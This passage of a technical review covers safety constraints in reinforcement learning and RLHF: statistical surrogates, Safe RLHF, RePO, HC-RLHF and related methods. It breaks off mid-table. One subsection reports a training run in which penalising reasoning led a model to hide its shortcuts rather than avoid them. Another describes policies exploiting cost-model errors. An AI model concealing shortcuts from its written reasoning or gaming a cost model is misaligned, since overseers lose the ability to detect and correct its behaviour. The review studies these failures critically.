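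Cantelli's inequality has the advantage of using every episode. At δ = 2 per cent, only 20 episodes in a batch of 1,000 determine the CVaR, and the batch may contain even fewer failures. The mean and variance it uses depend on all 1,000, so their estimates stay stable as δ shrinks, provided most episodes have some cost.

The paper compares its method, Canary, with two other trust-region methods at a 2 per cent limit. Each cell gives the average failure probability over the second half of training, and then the share of 30 runs in which it was within the limit.

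| Task | Canary (Cantelli) | CVaR-CPO (CVaR) | CPO (failure indicator) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking on a limited battery | 0.2%, 100% | 3.8%, 0% | 3.0%, 0% |
| Reaching a goal among hazards | 1.1%, 87% | 1.5%, 87% | 6.0%, 0% |
| Crossing an icy lake | 1.6%, 87% | 2.0%, 53% | 4.1%, 7% |

CVaR is a sound surrogate, but CVaR-CPO often exceeded the limit, so its training can't have kept the true CVaR within bounds. Canary also violated its surrogate constraint at the end of every run on the first two tasks. Its low failure rates there are empirical and not guaranteed by a proof, and Cantelli's inequality was conservative enough to make up for the optimiser's error. Canary earned the least reward of the three methods on every task.

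Assuming a normal distribution would make the bound much less strict, but it would also make it unsound. On the walking task, Canary's typical mean cost was 6.1 standard deviations below the limit. A normal distribution would put the failure probability at about one in a billion, roughly two million times lower than the measured rate.

### Following the gradient of the safety probability

Training doesn't need a surrogate if it can estimate the gradient of the safety probability directly. Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2022) show in *Policy Gradients for Probabilistic Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that this gradient is the policy gradient from the first section, E[G · Σ ∇ log π(a|s)], with the score G equal to 1 if the whole episode is safe and 0 otherwise.

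In this form, only fully safe episodes change the policy, so an episode that is safe for 99 steps and fails on the last contributes nothing. Such estimates also carry little information when failures are rare.

Chen and colleagues (2023) replace G with a separate weight at each step. While the episode is still safe, the weight is the probability of staying safe for the rest of it, given the current state and action. Once the episode becomes unsafe, the weight is zero. With these weights, the 99 safe steps contribute to the update. The paper proves that the weights vary less than G, but the proof leaves out the ∇ log π terms they multiply. The probability of staying safe also has to be learned, and errors in the estimate bias the gradient. For one navigation task, the authors estimated this probability with a sigmoid of the distance to the nearest obstacle. That estimate is acceptable for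 choosing an update direction, but it would not prove that the policy is safe.

They tested the method on a simulated lunar lander with a speed limit and on two navigation tasks. The table gives the share of episodes that were safe throughout.

| Task | No constraint | Average limit | Probability limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar lander | 84.3% | 89.0% | 95.3% |
| Point robot | 80.6% | 89.4% | 94.3% |
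| Car robot | 79.9% | 89.4% | 99.1% |

The target for the lander was 95 per cent. A policy with E[N] ≤ 0.05 would have reached it, so the average-limit baseline either missed that limit or trained on a looser one. On the car task, the probability limit also gave almost twice the reward of the average limit, 14.6 against 7.9. On the point task, the probability limit gave 6.8 and the average limit 5.6, with standard deviations of about 6, so the difference may be due to chance.

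The method adjusts a Lagrange multiplier during training, and its safety theorem covers only the average safety probability of all the policies it produces. As with other multiplier methods, the last policy may be less safe than this average. The theorem also assumes that the policy is almost fully optimised before each change to the multiplier, but the experiments used one policy update per change.

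A model of the robot's motion can provide the gradient without real failures. Polymenakos, Abate and Roberts (2017), in *Safe Policy Search Using Gaussian Process Models*, learn such a model from data, along with its uncertainty. They calculate the probability of being safe at each step, multiply these probabilities together and differentiate the product. If the product is too low, they don't run the policy on the real system, and they optimise it again with more weight on safety.

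Multiplying the probabilities that each step is safe treats the steps as independent. If each of 50 steps has a 1 per cent chance of being unsafe, the product implies a 39 per cent chance of failure. The true figure could be as low as 1 per cent, if the same episodes are unsafe at every step, or as high as 50 per cent, if no episode is unsafe at more than one step. The product can therefore understate the risk, so it is not a sound surrogate, even with a perfect model. Adding the probabilities that each step is unsafe is sound and gives 50 per cent, the same bound as Markov's inequality.

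### Limiting the worst cost in an episode

Some requirements limit the cost at every step, such as a maximum speed or a maximum force for a robot's grip. An episode meets such a limit exactly when its highest cost does. *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents a method, ASCPO, that turns this maximum into a sum so that the usual algorithms can handle it. The policy's input includes the highest cost so far, and each step adds to the sum only the amount by which it raises that maximum. Costs of 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.9 add 0.2, 0.3, 0 and 0.4, which sum to the maximum of 0.9.

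An earlier method limited the average of this maximum, which still allows many episodes to exceed the limit. ASCPO also takes the variance V into account and requires

E[maximum cost] + kV ≤ w,

where w is the limit and k sets the strictness. Like constrained policy optimisation, it uses data from the current policy to bound these quantities for the next one. Zhao and colleagues report fewer violations than earlier methods on simulated walking robots.

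By Cantelli's inequality, the probability of staying within the limit is at least 1 − 1/(k²ψ + 1), where ψ is the smallest variance of any policy. This guarantee is weak when ψ is small. If ψ is 0.01, k = 10 guarantees only 50 per cent, and 95 per cent requires a k of about 44. If some policy has the same maximum cost in every episode, ψ is zero and so is the guaranteed probability. The same k also gives a different guarantee if cost is measured in different units. Adding k standard deviations, rather than k times the variance, would guarantee 1 − 1/(k² + 1) for every policy, whatever the units.

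### What finite samples add

All these bounds use true averages and probabilities, which a learner has to estimate. Ruling out a failure rate of 0.1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence takes about 3,000 passed tests, compared with the 300 needed for 1 per cent. If some tests fail, the observed failure rate must be well below the limit. To establish a 5 per cent limit with the same confidence from 1,000 episodes, an exact binomial calculation allows at most 38 failures, while Hoeffding's inequality, a simpler bound common in proofs, allows only 11.

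The test episodes must also be new, because training tries many policies and favours those that happened to do well on its data. If 100 policies each fail 2 per cent of the time, about 13 of them will have no failures in 100 episodes. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) therefore tests the final candidate on fresh trajectories. The method accepts the policy only if an upper confidence bound on each failure probability is within its limit, and otherwise returns "UNRESOLVED". A safe policy may get this result if the test is too short.

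Another approach builds the allowance for sampling error into the optimisation. *Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment* (2026) sets a stricter limit on the failure rate in its samples, so that the true limit holds with high probability. Dal Torrione and colleagues vary the extra margin between policies, making it larger where the estimated outcome is noisier. Their basic analysis suggests that halving the margin takes 16 times as much data. If some policy can comfortably exceed the target, a refined analysis reduces this to a little over four times.

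Guarantees during training need far more data, because each update also depends on an estimated gradient. In the theorem of Mestres and colleagues, the number of episodes needed to estimate the gradient grows slightly faster than the number of policy parameters. Suppose every sampled value and gradient entry lies between −1 and 1, the allowed error is 0.1 and each update may fail with probability 5 per cent. The cost estimate then needs about 900 episodes, but the gradient of a policy with 100,000 parameters needs about 320 million. Their experiments used fewer episodes than the theorem requires, yet the policies were much safer than it guarantees. Standard algorithms use learned value estimates, which are biased. More episodes would not remove this bias, and Mestres and colleagues have no tight bound on it.

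## What do safety constraints guarantee when language models are trained?

For a language model, the state is a user's prompt and an episode is usually a single response. No formula can check whether a response is harmful, so most methods train a second network to score harm and then limit the average score. The strongest statistical guarantee so far covers only the second network's average score on prompts like those in the test set.

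### Safe RLHF

Developers usually train assistants with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that its responses score higher. A penalty on the KL divergence keeps the language model close to its starting version, called the reference model.

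*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) added a safety constraint. Annotators ranked responses separately for helpfulness and harm, and labelled a response safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. The helpfulness rankings train the reward model R. The harm rankings and safety labels train a cost model C, which should give harmful responses a positive score and harmless ones a negative score.

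Dai and colleagues start from the hard constraint that the cost C is at most zero for every prompt and every response. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee this, so they limit the average cost instead and enforce the limit with a Lagrange multiplier. They call the result a "surrogate objective".

Researchers applied the method to Alpaca-7B, a small assistant model, in three rounds. Before the second and third rounds, they searched for prompts that still led to harmful responses. On the evaluation prompts, the share of responses that annotators labelled harmful fell from 53.08 to 2.45 per cent.

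The average cost does not guarantee such a low share of harmful responses. Markov's inequality applies only to quantities with a known lower bound, and these costs can be negative. If no cost is below −20, an average of −10 still allows almost half of the responses to be harmful. If costs have no lower bound, the average does not limit that share.

### Safe answers that pay for harmful ones

*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls this problem safety compensation. In its example, a model answers two prompts with costs of −10 and +5. The average cost is −2.5, so the model meets a limit of zero even though its second answer is harmful.

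Their method, RePO, replaces each cost with the rectified cost max(C, 0). The two answers then have rectified costs of 0 and 5, which average 2.5. Rectified costs are never negative, so requiring their average to be zero is equivalent to imposing the hard constraint.

At each update, RePO divides a batch of responses into safe and harmful ones. It uses the safe ones only to improve helpfulness. For the harmful ones, it weighs helpfulness against cost, giving the cost a weight λ that grows with the average rectified cost and never falls.

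Peng and colleagues tested Safe RLHF and RePO on prompts where Alpaca-7B already had an average cost below zero but nearly half of its responses were harmful. Safe RLHF hardly improved safety there, because the model already met its constraint. RePO steadily reduced the number of harmful responses.

The main results are below. The first two columns of figures use the same cost model that RePO and Safe RLHF trained on. The third uses GPT-4o as a judge, mostly on different prompts. *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (Wachi, Tran and colleagues, 2024) introduced SACPO, which learns directly from comparisons and needs no cost model.

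| Starting model | Method | Average cost | Safe by the cost model | Safe by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 6.24 | 43.99% | 23.74% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.58% | 51.16% |
| Alpaca-7B | SACPO | −8.32 | 80.72% | 59.50% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.85 | 96.08% | 72.03% |
| Llama3.2-3B | None | 7.51 | 41.59% | 21.98% |
| Llama3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.74% | 45.91% |
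| Llama3.2-3B | SACPO | 4.12 | 53.73% | 24.95% |
| Llama3.2-3B | RePO | −12.43 | 91.46% | 68.60% |

Safe RLHF brought Alpaca-7B's average cost far below zero, but the cost model still classified more than 9 per cent of its responses as harmful. RePO did better on every safety measure and also raised the average helpfulness score slightly. The Llama comparison is more controlled, because the Alpaca baselines were public models that other teams had trained. However, Peng and colleagues still used different learning rates for RePO and Safe RLHF on Llama.

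### Can a finite penalty enforce the hard constraint?

Peng and colleagues prove that the hard-constrained problem is equivalent to one in which λ takes its worst possible value for each policy. Raising λ without limit makes the objective infinitely bad for any policy with positive rectified cost, and λ has no effect on a policy with none. The proof therefore needs an unlimited λ, but the experiments capped it at 15 for Alpaca-7B and 80 for Llama3.2-3B.

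A finite penalty weight can be enough to enforce an ordinary limit on average cost, because a linear penalty is exact once its weight exceeds the optimal multiplier. Wachi and colleagues bound that multiplier by the reward difference between the best policy and a more cautious one, divided by ξ, the amount by which the cautious policy's cost is below the limit. If the reward difference is 2 and ξ is 0.5, the multiplier is at most 4. A rectified cost is never negative, so if the limit is zero, no policy can be below it, ξ is zero, and the bound gives no finite value. Peng and colleagues cite this lack of slack as a reason not to use an ordinary multiplier.

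With a KL penalty, no finite weight is enough. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, derive the best policy for a fixed weight on the cost. With the rectified cost, their formula becomes

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp((R − λ max(C, 0))/β),

where π_ref is the reference model and β is the weight on the KL penalty. The exponential is never zero, so every harmful response that the reference model could give keeps some probability.

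Training can make a mildly harmful response more likely. Suppose β is 1, and a harmful response has a cost of 0.1 and a reward 2 higher than a safe one. At λ = 15, training multiplies the odds of the harmful response against the safe one by exp(2 − 1.5), or about 1.6. At λ = 80, the factor is about 0.002, which is small but not zero.

A softmax gives every possible next word, and therefore every possible text, a positive probability. If even one harmful response to a prompt exists, a network with a softmax cannot meet the hard constraint exactly unless the sampler discards unlikely words. Without that step, neither of the two problems that the theorem equates has a solution.

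A finite penalty weight limits the average severity of harm. Suppose ignoring safety could improve the training objective by at most G compared with the best harmless policy. The optimal policy for weight λ then has an average rectified cost of at most G/λ, because any larger penalty would outweigh the gain. If G is 3 and λ is 15, the average is at most 0.2, so by Markov's inequality at most 4 per cent of responses have a cost of 5 or more. These bounds are guaranteed only if training finds the optimal policy.

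### A test that can reject the model

Neither Safe RLHF nor RePO checks whether the finished model meets its constraint on new prompts. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add such a check. Their method, HC-RLHF, takes a limit τ on average cost and an acceptable probability of error δ, and works as follows:

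1. It sets aside some of the prompts for a final test.
2. It trains a candidate model on the rest, using a deliberately pessimistic constraint. The average cost plus a multiple of the standard deviation must be at most τ.
3. It generates a response to each test prompt and scores it with the cost model.
4. It computes an upper confidence bound on the true average cost, which is the test average plus t·s/√m. Here s is the standard deviation of the m scores, and t comes from Student's t-distribution.
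5. If this bound is within the limit, it returns the model. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found".

With 4,000 test prompts, a standard deviation of 10 and δ = 0.1, the term t·s/√m is about 0.2. A candidate therefore passes a limit of zero if its average test cost is −0.2 or lower. (The printed algorithm compares the bound with zero instead of τ. For a limit of −9, it would accept a model with an average cost of −1.)

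The pessimistic training constraint is much stricter than the final test. It multiplies the allowance for noise in each training batch by 4 and the allowance for the final test by 2. With batches of 64 and the same standard deviation, the candidate would need an average cost of about −7 to satisfy a limit of zero.

Chittepu and colleagues prove that the probability that HC-RLHF returns a model with an average cost above τ is at most δ. This bound covers all runs, including those that return no model, which count as safe. With δ = 0.1, more than 10 per cent of the returned models can therefore be unsafe. For example, suppose 95 per cent of candidates are just over the limit and a tenth of those pass by luck, while the other 5 per cent are safe and always pass. The method then returns an unsafe model in 9.5 per cent of runs, which the theorem allows, but about two-thirds of the models it returns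 are unsafe.

To test the guarantee, Chittepu and colleagues ran HC-RLHF 30 times on the small model Qwen2-1.5B, with τ = 0, δ = 0.1 and training sets of 1,000 prompts. It never returned an unsafe model. If the runs were independent, 30 successes would be just enough to show with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 10 per cent, but they were not fully independent because the training sets were random resamples of the same data. Every candidate passed the final test, so the experiment shows that pessimistic training worked but does not show that the test can catch an unsafe model.

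Another experiment compared HC-RLHF with Safe RLHF on Llama3.2-3B at limits of 0, −4, −7, −9 and −12. HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF missed −9 and −12. Each method had only one run per limit, and Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that this is too few to establish a failure rate. HC-RLHF's stricter training constraint may also explain the difference, and Safe RLHF might have met the same limits if it had been trained to a lower average.

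The guarantee covers less than the word "safe" suggests:

- It limits the average cost, so safe answers can still pay for harmful ones.
- It uses the cost model's scores. HC-RLHF trains its cost model only on comparisons, without the safety labels of Dai and colleagues. Adding 10 to every score for a prompt would not change any predicted comparison, so a score of zero need not separate safe responses from harmful ones.
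- It assumes that users send the same mix of prompts as in the test. Suppose 1 per cent of test prompts have an average cost of +5 and the rest have −3, for an overall average of −2.92. If attackers raise the share of dangerous prompts to half, the average becomes +1.
- It assumes that the average of the test scores follows a normal distribution, which is a reasonable approximation for large tests.

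The first weakness is easy to reduce, because the same kind of test could count harmful responses instead of averaging their costs. The resulting guarantee would still depend on the mix of prompts and on either the cost model or human labels.

### A fixed penalty on the average

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, replace the changing multiplier with a fixed weight. Their method, CS-RLHF, maximises

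average reward − λ · max(average cost − d, 0).

RePO rectifies each cost before averaging, whereas CS-RLHF rectifies the average. With a limit of zero, CS-RLHF's formula would give no penalty to the answers with costs of −10 and +5.

The cost model in CS-RLHF makes this problem less severe because its scores are probabilities of harm, between 0 and 1, which limits how much a very safe answer can lower the average. If the average can be at most 0.1, nine answers that score 0 can still offset one that scores 1, but by Markov's inequality at most a fifth of all answers can score 0.5 or more.

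Pandit and colleagues state that the average cost exceeds the limit by at most ε if the penalty weight λ is at least R_max/ε, where rewards lie between −R_max and R_max. The weight needs to be twice as large, because two such rewards can differ by 2R_max. With R_max = 10 and ε = 0.01, λ would have to be 2,000. In practice they choose a moderate weight without using R_max, so the theorem does not bound how far their trained models can exceed the limit. A moderate weight can still be enough, because an average limit above zero leaves slack, which means some finite weight enforces the limit exactly.

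### Constraining the whole distribution of costs

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) presents RAD, which compares the full distribution of a model's costs, or harm scores, with that of the reference model. RAD aims to give the new model a lower cost than the reference model at every quantile, from the least harmful responses to the most harmful.

The constraint that RAD optimises does not enforce this aim, because it ignores the quantiles where the new model has a higher cost than the reference model. It adds up the reductions in cost at the other quantiles, weighted by probability, and requires the total to reach a value κ. Suppose the reference model's responses have costs of −5, −5, 5 and 5 with equal probability, and the new model's have −45, −5, 5 and 50. The total is 40/4 = 10, which meets the κ of 10 used in the experiments, but the worst cost has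 risen from 5 to 50 and the mean cost from 0 to 1.25.

Chittepu and colleagues account for this in their theory, which guarantees improvement only if the new model nowhere has a higher cost than the reference model. They report that the reverse gaps typically approach zero late in training. A sound constraint would limit those gaps directly, but it would still guarantee only that the new model is no worse than the reference model, which may itself be harmful.

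RAD can also give some quantiles more weight than others. In experiments on Qwen2.5-3B, the version that did best counts only the most harmful responses, as conditional value at risk does. By the cost model's scores, 97 per cent of its responses were safe, compared with 93 per cent for Safe RLHF. Two other versions scored below Safe RLHF, with 92 per cent for equal weights and 88 per cent for a focus on a single quantile, although the paper describes RAD as consistently safer.

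The advantage was smaller on HarmBench, a separate set of harmful prompts, where GPT-4o-mini judged the responses. The version that focuses on the most harmful responses won 28.6 per cent of comparisons with Safe RLHF, lost 24.9 per cent and tied the rest.

### Choosing safer responses from a frozen model

LARA, the method in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment*, leaves the language model unchanged. In its simplest form, the model writes several responses to a prompt, and the system returns the one with the highest R − λC. A higher λ lowers the average cost, so a simple search on a small set of prompts can find the λ at which the average cost just meets the limit.

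The theory behind this search concerns a policy that reweights all possible responses. Choosing the best of a few samples only approximates that policy, although it met the limit in the experiments. Chittepu and colleagues call the calibrated λ a heuristic when the system instead steers the model word by word.

Choosing among samples also can't help if they are all harmful. If 90 per cent of a model's responses to some prompt are harmful, 16 independent samples will all be harmful about 19 per cent of the time. A separate rule could make the system refuse in such cases. LARA's best version performed nearly as well as some methods that retrain the model, but Safe RLHF had the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness.

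### Errors in the cost model

All of these methods except SACPO depend on a learned cost model. The cost model that Dai and colleagues trained on data from all three rounds agreed with human safety labels on 85.83 per cent of test responses, and with human rankings on 70.44 per cent. The annotators' own agreement on safety was only 66.53 per cent, which limits how accurate any such model can be.

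A language model that always satisfies its cost constraint can still give harmful responses if the cost model makes mistakes. Suppose half of the language model's responses are harmful, and the cost model misclassifies 14 per cent of the harmful responses and 14 per cent of the harmless ones. If the language model gave only the responses that the cost model classifies as harmless, 14 per cent of them would be harmful.

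Training can raise this share by favouring the harmful responses that the cost model misses. If their reward is 1 higher than that of the safe responses and β is 1, their odds rise by a factor of about 2.7, and the harmful share becomes 31 per cent. This is called over-optimisation, where the measured score keeps improving but more and more of the improvement comes from errors in the score. The KL penalty limits this by keeping the language model close to the reference model. Peng and colleagues also adjust the scale of the reward and cost to prevent the model from producing meaningless text that scores well.

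Their results contain a possible sign that Safe RLHF over-optimised the cost model it was trained on. On Alpaca-7B, that cost model rated Safe RLHF safer than SACPO, which had not trained on it, but GPT-4o rated SACPO safer. The evidence is weak, because the judges mostly saw different prompts and they ranked the two methods in the same order on Llama3.2-3B. Training also does not explain the whole gap between the judges, since they already differed by about 20 percentage points on Alpaca-7B before either method was applied.

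LARA's results show a similar disagreement. Changing λ clearly affected the scores from separate reward and cost models, but hardly affected GPT-4o-mini's ratings of the chosen responses. Chittepu and colleagues attribute this to the GPT judge conflating helpfulness and harmlessness, since its ratings of the two had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the separate models. They may be right, but the results would look much the same if λ mainly changed features that cost models penalise but that have little to do with harm.

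Pandit and colleagues found that Safe RLHF's cost model reacts to alarming words even in harmless answers. For a prompt asking for help obtaining sensitive information from government databases, it scored as unsafe a refusal describing social engineering as dangerous and unethical. Errors like this train the language model to avoid certain words, even in a warning.

They blame the use of comparisons, arguing that the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of safety labels, so the pairs outweigh the labels. This argument does not fit the loss function of Dai and colleagues, which includes the safety labels of both responses in every pair. Pandit and colleagues train their cost model on safety labels alone, and report about 92 per cent agreement with human judgments. Dai and colleagues had tried using a classifier's scores as the cost, and found that these reduced harm much less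 than scores from a model also trained on rankings. The two teams used different data, so their results don't settle which approach is better.

### When a penalty hides the violation

A constraint can also fail because it measures only the visible signs of a violation. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, which can reveal that a model is taking a shortcut instead of doing the task as intended. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to this written reasoning.

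Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61 per cent, while the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. The penalty was an unsound surrogate for "take no shortcuts" because the model could reduce it just as well by leaving shortcuts out of its reasoning as by avoiding them.

The training also made the remaining shortcuts harder to find, because anyone relying on the written reasoning would have missed a larger share of them. With most errors in a cost model, the response itself can still be inspected, so a better judge can find the harm later. Google cites this training as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

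## What does a conservative threshold cost, and how can the cost be reduced?

A sound surrogate that is stricter than the hard constraint can cause three problems. A robot that must keep more clearance than it needs may take a longer route and earn less reward. An engineer who relies on the surrogate may reject a finished policy that is safe. And if the surrogate requires more clearance than any route allows, training finds no acceptable policy. Engineers can reduce these problems by making the surrogate more accurate, or by training on whatever surrogate works best and checking the exact constraint afterwards.

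### The price of a tighter limit

Lowering the limit on average cost by a small amount ε reduces the best achievable reward by about λε, where λ is the optimal Lagrange multiplier for the original limit.

Tightening the threshold from d to d − ε lowers the best achievable reward by at least λε. In a constrained Markov decision process, J(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d) is at most R(d) for every policy π, so a policy whose cost is at most d − ε has a reward of at most R(d) − λε.

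Mixing two policies gives an upper bound on the reward lost by tightening the limit from d to d − ε. Suppose a cautious policy has average cost d − φ and average reward R_safe, and the best policy under the limit d has average reward R(d). Running the cautious policy in a fraction ε/φ of episodes and the best policy in the rest keeps the average cost at or below d − ε, and loses ε(R(d) − R_safe)/φ in reward. *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach* (Bai, Bedi and colleagues, 2021) proves a bound of this kind for rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1, where the loss is at most ε/φ.

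For the robot that can take a shortcut through a crowd, the multiplier is 1. Lowering its cost limit from 0.1 to 0.05 halves its reward, from 0.1 to 0.05. The cautious policy, which never takes the shortcut, has a φ of 0.1 and gets no reward, so the upper bound on the lost reward is also 0.05.

Together, the two bounds give the limit on λ from the section on language models, (R(d) − R_safe)/φ. *Provably Efficient Primal-Dual Reinforcement Learning for CMDPs with Non-stationary Objectives and Constraints* (2022) proves the same limit for environments that change from one episode to the next. With several constraints, the loss is about Σ λᵢεᵢ. If one policy satisfies every constraint with a margin of at least φ, the multipliers sum to at most 1/φ for suitably scaled rewards, according to *A Primal-Dual Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Linear MDPs* (2024). A long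 list of constraints therefore doesn't by itself make the loss large, but the loss can be large when even the most cautious policy satisfies them with only a small margin.

If the tightening ε exceeds the largest available slack φ, no policy meets the tightened limit. *Policy-based Primal-Dual Methods for Concave CMDP with Variance Reduction* (2022) therefore keeps ε below φ. *A Near-Optimal Primal-Dual Method for Off-Policy Learning in CMDP* (2022) shows that methods that learn only from recorded data can't guarantee zero violation without such slack.

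### What a soft minimum costs

A soft minimum over n margins accepts every path whose smallest margin exceeds (log n)/k, so it reduces performance by no more than tightening the constraint by that amount would. With 100 waypoints, k must be at least 92 to keep that amount under 0.05.

Suppose a robot follows a half-circle around a pillar, as close as the constraint allows. Each extra metre of clearance adds π metres to the route, so the multiplier is about 3.1. All the margins are equal, so the soft minimum is as conservative as it can be. At k = 10, the robot must stay 46 centimetres further out than the hard constraint requires, which adds about 1.4 metres to the route. Raising k to 92 reduces the extra clearance to 5 centimetres and the extra distance to 16 centimetres.

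The formula λε can badly underestimate the loss for a single path, because paths can't be mixed as policies can. If a gap between two shelves leaves the robot 4 centimetres on each side, tightening the constraint by 3 centimetres causes no loss. Tightening it by 5 centimetres closes the gap, and the robot must take another route, which may be much longer. If there is no other route, as in the narrow tunnel that Gilpin and colleagues tested, the problem has no solution.

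### Measured losses

Damera and colleagues measured how much effort soundness added for the wheeled robot that had to avoid a red disc. With a required margin of 20 centimetres, the path found with the sound log-sum-exp score took 1 per cent more effort than the path found with the plain, unsound version, and the sparsemax path took 4 per cent more. The plain version's path had a margin of only 14.6 centimetres, so some of the extra effort was needed to satisfy the constraint.

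The trade-off was worse for their robot arm, which had to meet its constraints but needed no extra margin. The table gives the results for 40-second tasks after 100 updates. Effort is relative to the starting trajectory, and each range covers two sets of runs, one starting from shallower violations and the other from deeper ones.

| Score | Median true robustness | Median effort |
|---|---|---|
| Sparsemax | 0.166 to 0.172 | 97% to 98% |
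| Sound log-sum-exp | 0.083 to 0.097 | 94% |
| Generalised mean, sharper setting | 0.009 to 0.014 | 65% to 67% |

At a threshold of zero, the generalised mean accepts exactly the safe trajectories, so the solver could keep reducing effort until almost no margin was left. With the other two scores, it had to stop earlier, which left more margin. That extra margin would protect the arm against small disturbances, but the task didn't require it.

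In reinforcement learning, experiments with different cost limits give less regular results. *OmniPiano* (2026), a benchmark in which simulated hands play the piano, tests four limits on actuator power, from 4.32 to 144. Constrained policy optimisation (CPO) earned less reward and pressed the keys less accurately under the two strictest limits. Another algorithm, CUP, was least accurate under the loosest limit. Each limit had only three runs, and a looser limit can't lower the best achievable reward, so the CUP result must come from imperfect training or chance. Both algorithms still exceeded the strictest limit after 5 million steps.

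The reward lost to a conservative threshold also depends on the task. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) tests six simulated tasks under the same cost limit of 20, although they usually have separate limits. On two of them, pushing an object and pressing buttons, every method's reward fell to near zero. On a third, reaching a goal, one method incurred a cost of 8.2 and earned a reward of 5.8, while another incurred 18.5 and earned 23.4. The methods also learned their costs differently, so caution may not explain the whole gap.

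It is hard to choose a point on this trade-off with a fixed penalty on cost. *HASARD* (2025), a benchmark for agents that act from camera images, tested penalty weights from 0.1 to 2.0. Lower cost came with lower reward, and the result was very sensitive to the weight. Extensive tuning produced many different trade-offs but could not make the method meet a given cost limit.

*Decoupled Guidance Diffusion for Adaptive Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains one model that adapts to a cost limit chosen after training. The model's reward rose as the limit was loosened from 10 to 20 to 30, and its cost stayed below a limit that rose from 1 to 3 to 10 within an episode. An operator can therefore measure how much reward is lost at a tighter limit before choosing one, although these measurements don't guarantee the same results in later use.

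### Raising the sharpness during training

Training can start with a low k, which spreads the gradient more evenly, and gradually move to a high k, which is more accurate. *STLCG++* describes this as common practice in deep learning.

This schedule is safe for a soft minimum because a fixed path's score s never falls as k increases. To see why, let aᵢ = exp(−hᵢ). Then exp(−s) equals (Σ aᵢᵏ)^(1/k), the k-norm of the aᵢ, which never increases with k. A path with a positive score at k = 10 therefore still has one at k = 100. Each increase in k can add acceptable paths but removes none, so a solver can start each stage from the path it found in the previous one.

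Each doubling of k halves the worst-case tightening but can let the gradient change twice as fast, so the solver may need smaller steps. Going from k = 10 to k = 92 takes a little over three doublings. Starting with a low k can fail if no path has a positive score at that k. The solver must then treat the constraint as a goal to approach, and enforce it only once k is high enough.

*Safety Modulation* (2025) schedules the cost limit itself, in the opposite direction. The limit starts at a multiple η of its final value d and falls to d in equal steps. With d = 25, η = 2 and a schedule of 100 epochs, the limit is 50 at the start and 37.5 halfway through. Early estimates of future cost are unreliable, and a strict limit at that stage can over-penalise the agent or trap it in a safe region before it has explored enough. Unlike raising k in a soft minimum, this schedule allows early policies to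 exceed the final limit, so it suits training in simulation.

### Fitting the margin to the case

A single safety margin used in every situation has to be large enough for the worst one. A margin that varies by situation can be smaller in most cases. For example, SafeAdapt could use a separate threshold for each state.

According to the formula Σ λᵢεᵢ, extra margin reduces performance least for constraints with small multipliers. Suppose a robot must keep clear of a pillar and stay below a speed limit that it never approaches. The multiplier for speed is zero, so a slightly stricter speed limit doesn't affect performance, whereas every extra centimetre of clearance lengthens the route. An engineer dealing with several sources of error should focus on reducing those that affect constraints with large multipliers.

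Margins that cover sampling error can shrink as data accumulate. Bai and colleagues tighten each constraint by an amount proportional to 1/√T, where T is the number of samples, so four times as much data halves the tightening. To come within ε of the best reward with no violation, their method needs on the order of ε⁻² samples, compared with ε⁻⁵ for the best earlier method. The proof requires a simulator that can restart from any state.

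They tested the method on a simulated queue with room for five customers and constraints on how they are admitted and served. Their formula gave a tightening of about 0.0075. With an assumed φ of 0.2, the loss should be at most about 4 per cent of the range of possible reward. Averaged over 200 runs, both constraints held, and the reward was similar to that without tightening. The theorem covers only the average over training runs, so the policy from a single run may exceed a limit slightly.

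The gap between a soft minimum and the true minimum comes from the formula, so more data can't reduce it. A higher k can, as can a tighter bound such as the entropy correction of Wei and colleagues or the sparsemax score. But sparsemax isn't tighter for every trajectory. At equal worst-case error, the robot arm's starting trajectories had sparsemax scores 0.17 below their true robustness, compared with 0.13 for the sound log-sum-exp score. A safe trajectory with a similar pattern of margins and a true robustness of 0.15 would pass with log-sum-exp and fail with sparsemax.

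### The paradox of certified training

A tighter bound is always better for checking a finished network, but it can be worse for training one. The evidence comes from image classifiers with the hard constraint that the correct label's logit must stay highest whenever each pixel changes by at most ε. Certified training computes a lower bound on how far the correct logit exceeds the others for every allowed image, and adjusts the network to raise that bound.

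Interval bound propagation, which SafeAdapt uses for ranges of parameters, gives the simplest bound, but it is loose and discards the dependence between values. Methods such as CROWN preserve some of that dependence by bounding each output with linear functions of the input.

Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021), in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, trained the same networks with five kinds of bound. The table shows the percentage of test images for which each method could then prove the classification correct and stable. MNIST contains handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs. A higher tightness score means the bound proved more on an ordinary network.

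| Bound used | Tightness | Continuous? | Low sensitivity? | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
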